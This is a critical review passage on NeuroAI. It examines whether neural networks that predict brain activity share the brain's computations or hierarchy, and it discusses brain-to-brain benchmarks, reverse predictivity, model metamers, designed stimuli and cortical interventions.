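Nastase and colleagues write that when a linear encoding model predicts brain activity well, it shows that a language model captures features the brain also encodes, but does not by itself demonstrate that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They list many differences between language models and the brain. Language models learn from far more text than any person could read, have exact access to thousands of earlier words, usually learn from text alone, and cannot act on the world to see what happens.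 They argue that both systems have arrived at a similar format, a distributed code across a large population of units.

Researchers can decode grammatical relations from a language model's activity, but this does not mean that those relations drive the model's computations. Likewise, finding a language model's features in the brain does not mean that they drive the brain's computations.

In *No country for old linguists*, a reply posted in September, Elliot Murphy (2026) accepts their rejection of "boxology", the habit of giving each language function its own box in the cortex, and thinks they make a strong case for alignment research. (This is not the Murphy who studied bias in centered kernel alignment.) But he objects that they sometimes move from alignment to "shared computational principles", and from there to language models as mechanistic models of natural language. Their conclusion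 describes a language model as a "fully mechanistic model", which Murphy argues is in tension with their own caveat. He holds that alignment can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms but cannot identify a mechanism on its own.

Murphy describes the gap as logical, causal and computational underdetermination, meaning that the evidence leaves several possibilities open in each respect. The linear networks with identical hidden layers but different outputs are a simple example.

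His criticism applies less to the phrase "fully mechanistic" in their conclusion than to the claim that the models' success has its roots in "the same computational principles that govern biological brains". "Fully mechanistic" can simply mean that researchers can inspect every step of a language model's computation. Nastase and colleagues stress this when they deny that the models are black boxes, and they are right, but it describes the language model, not the brain. The claim about shared principles is more ambitious, and its support depends on how much a principle has to specify.

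If the principle is only that many units jointly represent many features, the brain almost certainly follows it. Nastase and colleagues describe such distributed codes as nearly ubiquitous in the brain, including in the visual and motor systems. But image networks, protein models and untrained transformers use them too. A shared format therefore cannot explain why a language model predicts language areas better than a protein model does, and a high brain score adds little support for the claim that the format is shared. The evidence does count against an account in which single neurons stand for single symbols, the contrast Nastase and colleagues care about most.

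The format is even less informative about hierarchy. Nastase and colleagues allow for transformations between successive populations of neurons, like the layers of a network, and within a single population over time. Their account is therefore compatible with an order across areas, as in the visual cortex, an order in time, as in the inferior frontal gyrus, or neither.

Azizpour and colleagues doubted that the brain activates the coming word in advance, because a regression fitted to brain activity after word onset did not generalize to activity before onset. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that the debate is still open, but consider the result consistent with their framework, because the brain might anticipate a range of likely features without predicting one specific word. That is possible, but many researchers would also have counted the opposite result as support for prediction. In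 Bayesian terms, neither result can make a hypothesis much more probable if the hypothesis accommodates both. To make the idea testable, Nastase and colleagues would need to say what pattern of activity before a word would count against it.

In a review in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat successful prediction of brain activity as evidence that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing. They hold that stronger claims about mechanism also need behavioral, temporal, causal and biological evidence. Both sides could probably accept this position.

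### Models as tools and models as explanations

Researchers could resolve part of the dispute by saying whether they want a model to predict brain activity or to explain it. Prediction only requires accurate answers for new stimuli, however the model produces them, while an explanation has to identify what in the brain produces the response and what would change if part of that mechanism were different. A model can therefore be a useful predictive tool without explaining the brain activity it predicts.

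Networks are good tools for vision research. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used one to design images that raised activity at recording sites in monkey V4 above the highest level that natural images had produced. They regard such control as an important test of understanding, though they grant that there are other notions of understanding. Grujičić and Illari accept that networks have advanced prediction and control, but not that this progress amounts to explanation. Control is harder to achieve by accident than prediction, because the model has to be right about images unlike those used to fit it. But successful control does not show whether V4 computes its response in the same steps as the network.

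In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta examined artificial networks as models of the motor cortex and the visual system, and concluded that there is a trade-off between how accurately a model predicts and how much it helps scientists understand. A simple model with a few edge filters predicts V1 activity less accurately than a deep network does, but a person can see why it makes the predictions it does.

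The networks that St-Yves and colleagues trained on brain data fit this pattern, because their greater accuracy did not reveal how the brain is organized. Cao and Yamins would answer that scientists can understand a network without understanding every weight, by studying the task, architecture and learning rule that produced it, much as biologists understand a wing through the demands of flight. That answer is only as good as the contravariance principle, because it assumes that the task leaves few possible solutions. It also works better for networks trained on a task than for those trained to imitate recordings.

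Some researchers want to use language models as something between a tool and an explanation. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko calls them a "candidate model organism" for studying language, for which no animal is a good substitute. Nastase and colleagues similarly suggest that they could serve as "animal models" of human language. Mice differ from humans, but biologists can run experiments on them that they could never run on people. Biologists also have a reason to expect that a mechanism found in mice will exist in humans, because the two species share ancestors. Language models share no ancestry with the brain. Contravariance is meant to provide a different reason to expect shared mechanisms, which is that the model and the brain solve the same problem. Until researchers know how well this reasoning holds, they can use language models to generate hypotheses,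 but they have to test each one in people.

Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the organizations that released or began building such models in 2026. In a pair of essays published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on November 11, neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate two questions: whether accurate predictions of neural recordings will lead to an explanation of the brain, and whether a model has to include the body to provide one.

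Foundation models trained on brain recordings widen the gap between predicting the brain and explaining it. If a model trained on recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT) predicts IT activity, that is little evidence that brains and networks converge on the same solutions, because the model was built to make that prediction. The match is more surprising, and calls for an explanation, when the network learned only to recognize objects. A foundation model could still help explain the brain if researchers used it to find out which inputs and earlier activity a brain area depends on, then tested the answers in living tissue.

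Brain scores can do little to settle whether a model needs a body to share the brain's computations. In most of the vision experiments behind these scores, viewers keep their eyes still while pictures appear one at a time. Bowers and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, people move their eyes about three times a second, and the visual system has to combine what it sees from one glance to the next. A model without eye movements can score well on these experiments because they remove the need for them.

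## Do models match a brain as well as another brain does?

The noise ceiling limits brain scores, but people's brains differ, so even a second person's brain would usually score below it. Several research groups therefore use the match between two brains as the standard for models. They disagree about which aspects of that match a model has to reproduce.

### The brain-to-brain standard

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity matches that of individual brains as closely as those brains match each other. A model of a whole organism would also have to meet the requirement of Alan Turing's original test, that people cannot tell its behavior from a human's. Researchers who model a single brain area can apply the internal-activity requirement alone.

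The test works with any similarity measure M. For animals or people numbered i and j, researchers compute two sets of scores:

- brain to brain: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of individuals;
- model to brain: M(X_model, Xᵢ) for every individual.

A model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the model-to-brain distances and the brain-to-brain distances, and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from each other. Researchers choose the distance measure, so the same model can pass with linear regression and fail with representational similarity analysis (RSA).

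A model can pass this statistical test simply because a study has few individuals. For example, three monkeys give three brain-to-brain RSA scores and three model-to-brain scores. Even if every model score were lower than every brain score, a two-sided rank test would give p = 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The second condition helps, but researchers still have to decide how large a gap counts as systematic.

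Vision models come closer to the brain-to-brain level than to the noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain level on common recordings from macaque IT, human visual cortex and mouse visual cortex. Models fall clearly short of it for auditory cortex, language areas and the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that the commonly used object-recognition datasets leave little room for improvement, and that small further gains on them would not mean much.

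A model can also pass this test because the recordings are poor. Noise and small samples of neurons lower the measured match between two brains, so the model has a lower score to reach. Feather and colleagues therefore treat the measured brain-to-brain score as a lower bound on the true one, and recommend checking whether it rises with more neurons, images or repetitions. A model can even exceed the brain-to-brain score if it resembles an average brain more than any individual brain does.

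The test compares one area at a time, so a model could pass it for V1, V4 and IT even if its stages don't relate to one another as those areas do.

### Mappings that align one brain with another

The brain-to-brain standard doesn't specify how to convert one set of recordings into another. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individual animals as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, one-to-one pairings of neurons are stricter than linear maps, because every pairing is a linear map but most linear maps are not pairings.

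One-to-one pairing is too strict for real brains, since people can differ by a factor of two in how many neurons their cortex contains. A very flexible function has the opposite fault, because it could make different areas look alike. A good class has to align the same area across individuals and still keep different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues call this specificity and measure it with a silhouette score:

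s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and the same area's responses in other individuals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. These invented numbers show how a method can fail in either direction.

| Method | Same area (a) | Other areas (b) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Well chosen | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
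| Too flexible | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

They first tested several methods on a simulated population made up of copies of one AlexNet-style model of mouse visual cortex, each trained from a different random starting point. Each unit applied the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), and then added noise like that of a neuron's firing. Ridge regression predicted one copy's intermediate layers from another's only moderately well.

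The reason was the activation function. Before each layer applied it, the copies were close to linearly related. Afterward the relationship was weaker, and it recovered at the input to the next layer. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern "zippering", and they built it into a new mapping. If x is one copy's activity, the prediction for another copy is

softplus(W · softplus⁻¹(x)),

where W is a fitted linear map. The mapping undoes the activation function, applies the linear map and then restores the function. It predicted about as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, and it had higher specificity because it could not bend different layers into agreement so easily. It also had higher specificity than RSA. Soft matching, a looser form of one-to-one pairing, did worse on both counts, and even rated some adjacent layers as less alike than more distant ones.

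The zippering effect also limits Yamins and Nayebi's argument from hard tasks, which depends on a good linear map both before and after the activation function. In the middle layers of these simulated networks, the linear map was close only before the activation function, even though the copies had the same architecture and training objective.

Real recordings gave a similar ranking of the methods. The mouse data came from 31 animals and six visual areas, with 118 stimuli shown 50 times each. The researchers did not know the neurons' exact activation function, so they approximated it. The mapping with this approximation predicted one mouse's responses from other mice better than ridge regression did, and soft matching again did worst. With only 118 stimuli to fit and test the mappings, all the scores were low, so the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves.

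The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 natural images in V1, V2, V3, V4 and three higher regions. Ridge regression had the best accuracy and specificity, and accounting for the activation function did not help. Each voxel averages over many neurons, which may hide the function's effect. The best mapping therefore depends on the recording method as well as on the brain.

Thobani and colleagues also numbered the visual regions from 1 for V1 to 5 for the higher ones and compared these positions with how dissimilar the regions' responses were across people. The dissimilarities followed the expected order better when measured with ridge regression than with soft matching. This result supports a graded order in human visual cortex, but if researchers chose a mapping because it recovers that order, its results would not be independent evidence for a hierarchy.

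They conclude that a method can both predict accurately and identify a mechanism, because in each population one method did well at both. Avitan and Golan's recovery test is compatible with this conclusion, although it seemed to show the opposite. The silhouette score measures whether a method can tell one layer or area from another, mostly within a single kind of system, while the recovery test measured whether a method could tell rival networks apart. A mapping that distinguishes V1 from V4 may still fail to distinguish two rival models of V4.

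### Relations between areas

Höfling and colleagues began with the brain-to-brain standard and found that it could not separate many models. They compared their 47 models with 19 visual areas in the ten people who had watched the video clips. The models included:

- 26 copies of one convolutional network, each trained on a different task with the same indoor scenes;
- image classifiers and CLIP models;
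- video transformers trained to recognize actions;
- V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learned from unlabeled video by predicting hidden parts of it;
- VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes.

With linear regression, the best models matched or exceeded the average score between two individuals in most areas. In V1, a V-JEPA 2 model reached 110% of that level, and in LO1, part of the object-responsive cortex, a CLIP model reached 133%. The best model did worst in the motion-related area FST, at 79%. But the score between individuals in V1 was itself low, since the V-JEPA 2 model exceeded it while explaining only about 17% of the variance there.

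Höfling and colleagues also computed a higher benchmark, which they suggest may be more meaningful, by predicting each person's brain responses from the average of the other nine people's. Averaging reduces the noise in the predictor. With RSA, no model reached the lower benchmark. The best model reached 57% of it in V1 and 86% in V6, a dorsal area.

Most areas also had several models tied for best, often with different architectures, training data and objectives. The researchers counted a model as tied if its average score fell within a 95% interval for the best model's average, which they estimated by resampling the ten participants. This rule may exaggerate the number of ties because it does not compare the models within each participant.

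They then added a second-order test, which they call alignment pattern analysis. They take one area in one person, such as V1, and measure how well it matches each of the 19 visual areas in another person. These 19 scores are V1's alignment pattern. They do the same for a model, using the layer that best matches V1. The model passes if the two sets of scores rise and fall together across the areas, as measured by their correlation.

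Here is an invented example with four areas.

| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the V1 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Layer A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Layer B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.61 |

Layers A and B have the same score for V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But layer A matches areas further along the ventral stream less well, as a real V1 does, while layer B matches V4 and IT better than it matches V1.

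The pattern test examines a hierarchy more directly than a single score does because a hierarchy is a set of relations between areas. A layer can predict V1 well while also containing the features of later areas. But if V1 is an early stage, a model of V1 should be a poor linear predictor of areas that depend on more complex features. The brain hierarchy score also goes beyond single matches, but it measures the order of a whole network's layers, while the pattern test checks whether each matched layer has the right relations to the rest of the cortex.

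The brain's own patterns were consistent enough across people to serve as a reference. When measured with RSA, the correlation between one person's pattern and the average of the others' ranged from 0.68 in V4 and V8 to 0.91 in V1. The researchers also compared the patterns with estimates, from brain scans of 1,065 people, of how densely nerve fibers connect each pair of areas. The correlation was 0.82 for V1 and 0.80 for V2, but only 0.06 for V4. It was above chance in six of the 19 areas. The patterns therefore seem to reflect wiring mainly in early visual cortex.

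No model reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. The models with the highest scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns. V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores, but its patterns were unlike the brain's for most areas. With linear regression, it predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. Requiring a model to tie with the best one on both score and pattern ruled out V-JEPA 2 for most areas and left far fewer candidates.

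These results count against the claim that a layer and its best-matching area represent the same things. They are weaker evidence against the order of preferred layers, which could be correct even if every pattern were imperfect. The remaining candidates are only the best of those tested, because the second requirement compares models with one another, and all of them fell short of the brain. Because a correlation ignores overall level, a layer that predicts every area badly can have an excellent pattern, so the test is useful only alongside the ordinary score.

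The researchers chose each layer by its score before they examined its pattern of similarity to the other areas, so a layer with a slightly lower score might have had a better pattern. A matching pattern also doesn't show that one area's activity depends on another's, because it measures similarity, not the flow of signals.

### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model does not penalize a layer for features that the brain lacks. Suppose a layer has two unrelated units, and a brain area contains only neurons that copy the first. The layer predicts the area perfectly, but the area predicts one of the layer's units perfectly and the other not at all, an average of 50%. Muzellec and Kar (2025) named this second measurement, predicting the layer from the brain, reverse predictivity and applied it to recordings from macaque IT.

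York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the main image set contained 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylized forms. Models that explained about half the variance in IT often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from IT neurons. But when Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the results were similar in both directions.

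That control matters because researchers record from few neurons, while a network layer can have thousands of units. If the recordings contained too little information, they should also have predicted another monkey's neurons poorly. But the control may not remove the problem entirely, because if the electrodes reached similar parts of IT in both monkeys, they could have missed the same kinds of neuron in each, including some that resemble the unpredicted units. Thobani and colleagues also list neuron sampling as an unsolved problem for mapping from brain to model.

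Muzellec and Kar call model units "common" if neurons predict them well and "unique" if neurons predict them badly. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they report that the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart. This makes it less likely that the distinction is only an artifact of the recordings, and suggests that networks recognize objects partly with features that primates use little or not at all.

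Mapping in both directions can also separate models that score about the same in the usual direction, from network to brain. Thobani and colleagues compared networks that differed in how strongly training pushed neighboring units on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond alike. Ridge regression from network to brain barely distinguished them, but networks with an intermediate level of this pressure scored clearly higher when the regression ran from brain to network. Earlier work had found that this intermediate level best reproduced the layout of visual cortex.

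The reverse test, which predicts model units from neurons, could show whether a layer corresponds to a stage of the visual hierarchy or only contains that stage's features among others. For example, a transformer layer might still carry features from earlier layers. Muzellec and Kar tested only IT, so their results do not show whether the reverse match follows the order of the visual areas.

In a seminar summarized by Dodaro (2026, *CIAN Seminars*), Muzellec reported that larger models and training on a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity, while training on several behaviorally meaningful tasks improved both.

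Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to improve reverse predictivity by changing how a layer's variance spreads across its principal components. They modeled the variance of component i as roughly proportional to i^(−α), a power law. If α is 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and if α is 1.5, it has about 3%. They added a training penalty that pushed α toward a chosen value in one layer of a ResNet-50 that learned from unlabeled photographs, and compared that layer with 168 recording sites in macaque IT.

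Reverse predictivity rose from 12% of the variance to 29% in the group of models with the highest α. To combine the two directions, they used a score that is low when either direction is low:

2FR / (F + R),

where F is forward predictivity and R is reverse predictivity. It rose from about 20% to 31%.

They describe the network's loss in forward predictivity of IT as modest, but the formula suggests it was large. A reverse score of 12% and a combined score of 20% require a forward score of about 60%. The later reverse and combined scores, 29% and 31%, require a forward score of about 33%. These estimates are rough because the published scores are rounded and summarize several models.

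Reverse predictivity may also have improved partly because the layer became simpler. A steeper spectrum concentrates the layer's variance in fewer directions, which makes the layer easier to predict from a few neurons whether or not it is more like the brain. The improvement continued past an α of about 1, the value earlier work had reported for visual cortex, so it did not come from matching the brain's spectrum. The experiment shows that training can reduce the gap between forward and reverse predictivity, but not yet that it can make a network represent images more as IT does.

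### Which parts of the response a model recovers

Two models can also predict the same area equally well while capturing different parts of its activity. To measure this, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, first identify the patterns of voxel activity that are reliable within one person's brain. They split repeated scans of the same images into two halves, predict each half from the other, and find the directions in voxel space that these predictions repeatedly recover. Each direction uⱼ gets a weight ωⱼ that reflects how reliably it reappears.

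They then predict the same voxels from a model or from another person's brain. The directions these predictions span form the columns of a matrix Q. The coverage of direction uⱼ is ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖², which is 1 if the predictions can fully express that direction and 0 if they cannot express it at all. The main score is the weighted average of coverage over the first k directions. If three directions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and coverage of 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.75.

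The data were fMRI recordings of V1 to V4 from eight people who had all viewed the same 515 images. The first three directions carried 88.6% of the weight on average. Other people's brains recovered these reliable directions well, with an average coverage of 0.959 for the first direction and 0.868 for the first ten.

Nakamura and colleagues used this method to compare trained and untrained versions of four image networks. In 29 pairs, the two versions predicted a brain area with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of those pairs, their coverage differed by more than it usually did between two human brains with equally close accuracies, and in 21 the trained network recovered more. Equal scores for trained and untrained networks in early visual areas therefore don't rule out an effect of training on the match.

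A prediction that uses more directions can automatically cover more of the brain's activity, so the fitting procedure could have produced part of this difference. The difference remained when Nakamura and colleagues limited every prediction to two or three directions, which makes that explanation less likely.

Their method has not yet been used to test a hierarchy. They chose the layers in advance, and their recordings stop at V4, before the areas where trained and untrained networks differ most. Applying the method to every layer could help where several layers have almost the same brain score. If neighboring layers recovered the same directions, it would mean little that one of them scored highest. If shallow layers recovered the directions that V1 shares across people and deep layers recovered those of later areas, there would be evidence for a shared order beyond small differences in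 accuracy. Such a study would need repeated recordings from IT and a check that the reliable directions there are as stable as those in early visual cortex.

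## What happens when the model or the brain is changed deliberately?

Most of the evidence for a shared hierarchy comes from recording a network and a brain while both process the same stimuli. Deliberately changing the network or the brain is a stronger test, because two models that predict the same activity can still predict different effects of a change.

In this invented example, V1 and V2 respond to an image's contrast. In one model, V2 doubles the signal it receives from V1. In the other, V2 doubles the image's contrast and receives nothing from V1.

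| Condition | V1 | V2, if it depends on V1 | V2, if it depends only on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast of 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Contrast of 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Contrast of 3, with V1 silenced | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The two models make the same predictions for every image, so showing more images would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when an experimenter silences V1. The four separate networks that St-Yves and colleagues trained on V1 to V4 are a real example of the second model.

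In animals, silencing V1 greatly reduces activity in later areas, so the second model is wrong about the brain. But this result shows only that later areas depend on V1, which almost any model with a chain of stages would predict. A shared hierarchy implies something more specific. Let h be the activity of the layer that matches V1, and let f be the operations that turn it into the activity of the layer that matches V2. Changing h by an amount δ changes the later layer by

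f(h + δ) − f(h).

If the brain uses the same stages as a network, changing V1 should affect V2 in the way that an equivalent change to one network layer affects the next. A test of the hierarchy has to alter one stage and compare the effect on the next stage with the predicted effect. Most published experiments instead alter the stimulus, a whole network, or the last visual area before a decision. Sexton and Love replaced the activity of a single network layer, but measured the effect on the network's final answer rather than on the next layer.

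### Stimuli that a model designs or selects

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to design images that would control neurons in V4. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their recordings, three macaques saw 640 grayscale pictures of computer-rendered objects on natural backgrounds, as well as the designed images, and each image appeared between 31 and 51 times. Bashivan and colleagues modeled each recording site from the activity of AlexNet. They then searched for images predicted either to drive one site as strongly as possible or to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet.

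The method pushed single sites beyond their natural range. It also controlled whole populations of sites to a degree that Bashivan and colleagues call unprecedented, though "not yet perfect". The designed images were artificial patterns of pixels, so features that merely occur together in natural scenes can't easily explain the success.

However, a new image changes activity in the retina, V1 and V2 as well as V4, so the experiment tests the model's whole mapping from image to V4 activity, not the separate steps within it.

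In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. The researchers averaged the response to each sentence across the left hemisphere's language areas and across people, then fitted a ridge regression to predict that average from layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. They chose this layer because, of the model's 49 levels, it best predicted responses to held-out sentences. The regression's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

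They then used the regression to rank about 1.8 million sentences from large text collections. They selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses as "drive" sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest as "suppress" sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch". They tested both sets on new people. In three participants who read the sentences in a mixed order, responses were 85.7% higher for drive sentences than for ordinary ones and 97.5% lower for suppress sentences. In four others, who read each type in separate blocks, responses were 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

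The new participants and unusual sentences make this a harder test than predicting held-out sentences from the same collection. Across all 1,500 sentences in the mixed design, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model would reach 0.62, because people's responses differed.

A model could pass this test without sharing much of the brain's processing, though, because it had to predict only the overall strength of the response to each sentence, which depended partly on how unusual the sentence was. Among the ordinary sentences, the response correlated at −0.30 with the probability that GPT-2 XL assigned to the sentence and at −0.41 with people's ratings of how common it was. Testing sentences selected by these measures alone would show how much the encoding model adds.

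The language result also provides little evidence about the order of stages. The five language areas responded similarly to individual sentences, with correlations between areas of 0.47 to 0.83, so the researchers reasonably treated them as one target. Model-designed stimuli would support an ordered correspondence only if images or sentences chosen with a shallow layer controlled activity in early areas better than those chosen with a deep layer, and the reverse held in late areas.

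### Stimuli that a model layer cannot tell apart

A second way to use designed stimuli is to look for differences that barely affect a model's activations. Color scientists call two physically different lights metamers if they look identical to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They recorded the activations that a photograph or sound evoked at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise step by step until it evoked nearly the same activations at that stage.

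Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds two inputs. The inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both produce 4, so they are metamers for that layer. Later layers in a feedforward network receive only the 4, so they must also respond identically to both inputs. If people can still tell the two apart, the brain has kept a distinction that the layer lost.

An encoding model cannot repair this loss because, whatever its weights, it predicts the same brain response to a photograph and its metamer. Ordinary brain scores rarely reveal the problem because natural test images seldom include a pair that the layer represents the same way.

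Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks, including several that ranked near the top of a benchmark for predicting neural activity. About twenty people in each of two experiments sorted the images into 16 categories. They usually recognized metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell with depth and was near chance for the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly. The pattern was the same when 20 people tried to identify words in speech metamers from two speech networks.

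Networks trained without labels failed too, so the result does not depend on training with labels. Changes to the training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognize, but never as easy as natural stimuli. Some of these changes did not improve how well the networks predicted neural responses, so brain scores and metamers measure different things. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people failed to recognize, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that the task does not require it to ignore, and that these vary between networks.

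This evidence bears on the hierarchy more directly than the control experiments do, because it shows how the mismatch changes across a network's stages. Researchers often describe both the visual cortex and image networks as gradually learning to ignore irrelevant changes, such as an object's position. The metamers suggest that networks do this with depth but ignore different things from people. In a feedforward network, a distinction lost at one stage can't be recovered later, so any metamer for one stage is also a metamer for the stages after it. This partly explains the steady fall in recognition, so the depth at which the fall starts is more informative.

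The experiments measured people's judgments, so they cannot show which brain area makes the distinctions that a layer misses, but brain recordings could. If a middle layer corresponds to V4, a photograph and its metamer for that layer should evoke similar activity in V4 but different activity in V1. A network that passed this test at every stage would be much better evidence of shared stages than a set of preferred layers.

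### Training language models away from the brain

Researchers can also change the model. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) asked whether a language model needs to resemble the brain to be good at language. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI data from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

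They gave each model two training goals at once. One was the usual goal of predicting words. For the other, they attached an extra component that tried to predict brain activity from the model's last layer, and reversed the training signal that flowed from this component into the rest of the model. The component learned to predict the brain as well as it could, while the model learned to make that prediction fail. The combined loss was

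L = 0.1 · L_words + 10 · L_brain.

As a control, a second set of models was trained in the same way but with the brain images in shuffled order, so that the recordings no longer matched the text. The comparison included only cases where the "misaligned" model predicted the brain significantly worse than the control but did not differ significantly from it in predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, six of the eight participants met these conditions.

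To measure linguistic competence, Merlin and Toneva trained simple classifiers on each model's representations for more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. Averaged over all models and datasets, the controls won significantly more often. The results varied between combinations:

- BERT trained away from the *Harry Potter* recordings did worse in all five areas of language.
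- BERT with the *Moth* recordings, and Llama with the *Harry Potter* ones, did significantly worse in grammar and meaning.
- Llama with the *Moth* recordings did worse in grammar and word forms.
- GPT-2 showed a similar trend with *Harry Potter* that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and no consistent effect with *Moth*, where the training had removed less alignment.

When they averaged across the combinations, none of the five areas showed a significant difference by itself.

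Merlin and Toneva conclude that a language model needs brain alignment to keep its linguistic competence. Their experiment improves on correlating brain scores with test scores across models, because it changes alignment and then measures the effect. But the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the information predicting activity in language areas overlaps with the information the classifiers use.

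This overlap would be expected even if the brain had no special importance. The classifier tasks include identifying a sentence's length, words and parts of speech. Simple features such as sentence length and word meaning also account for most of what GPT-2 XL predicted in the recordings that Feghhi and colleagues analyzed. Training a model to hide whatever predicts brain activity would therefore remove some features that the classifiers need.

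The control does not rule this out. Shuffled recordings have no real relationship to the text, so the training had little information to remove. A better control would train a model to hide something else that is equally easy to predict from the text, such as how loudly a narrator read each phrase. If its linguistic scores fell just as much, the drop would not be specific to the brain.

The misaligned models predicted words about as well as the controls did, so their lower "competence" does not clearly mean that they became worse at language. The classifiers measure how easily a simple readout can extract linguistic information from a representation, but a model may use information that the readout misses. The study also counts how often one model significantly beats the other, which does not show how large the losses were.

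Merlin and Toneva also trained models toward the brain, and these models beat the controls in every setting. They did not always beat the original models, so part of their advantage over the controls may come from damage that the control training caused and training toward the brain avoided.

The experiment measured alignment only at the last layer, but in many studies the middle layers fit the brain best. Training that made the last layer less brain-like may have left the earlier layers largely intact. The experiment also did not test whether the layers follow the order of cortical areas.

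### Stimulating and silencing IT

In *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) temporarily silenced small patches of IT in monkeys. Silencing different patches impaired different object-recognition tasks, and silencing nearby patches had similar effects. How well a patch's neurons distinguished the objects in a task predicted whether silencing that patch would impair the task.

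To predict such effects, a model needs a physical layout, which standard networks lack. Topographic networks, such as those that Thobani and colleagues compared, place their units on a simulated sheet of cortex. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, added rules for how three interventions change the units' activity: electrical stimulation, a drug that silences neurons, and light that silences genetically modified neurons. They set these rules from earlier measurements of neurons and did not fit them to behavior.

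Schrimpf and colleagues tested a topographic model on five results from four monkey studies, including the effects of silencing IT on judging whether a face was male or female and the effects of stimulation on identifying faces. The model reproduced the main finding in all five, while a model with randomly placed units reproduced one. Encoding models, RSA and CKA ignore the positions of units, so interventions can reveal differences in layout between models that these methods miss. However, Schrimpf and colleagues only required the model to match each study's main qualitative claim, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

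The monkey results already existed when Schrimpf and colleagues tested their model. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used a topographic network to plan new experiments. They implanted grids of electrodes in the IT of two macaques and aligned each grid with a patch of the network's deepest layer, using responses to 4,000 computer-generated images. They modeled the effect of stimulation on a unit at distance d from the electrode as

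Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ),

where r₀ is a baseline firing rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the frequency of the electrical pulses, γ converts frequency into firing, r_max is a limit of 200 spikes per second, and λ grows with the current. If stimulation reaches the limit at the electrode, the model adds 200 spikes per second there, about 74 at distance λ and about 27 at distance 2λ.

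The monkeys saw an image and then chose which of two others it more closely resembled. The researchers simulated many combinations of electrode and image sequence, then tested those that the network predicted would shift the monkeys' choices most. In the first experiment, predicted and actual shifts were correlated (0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys), but the choices did not shift reliably in the intended direction overall. In the second experiment, which only one monkey could complete because the other's implant had deteriorated, the choices did shift that way (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the predicted shifts fell to 0.09.

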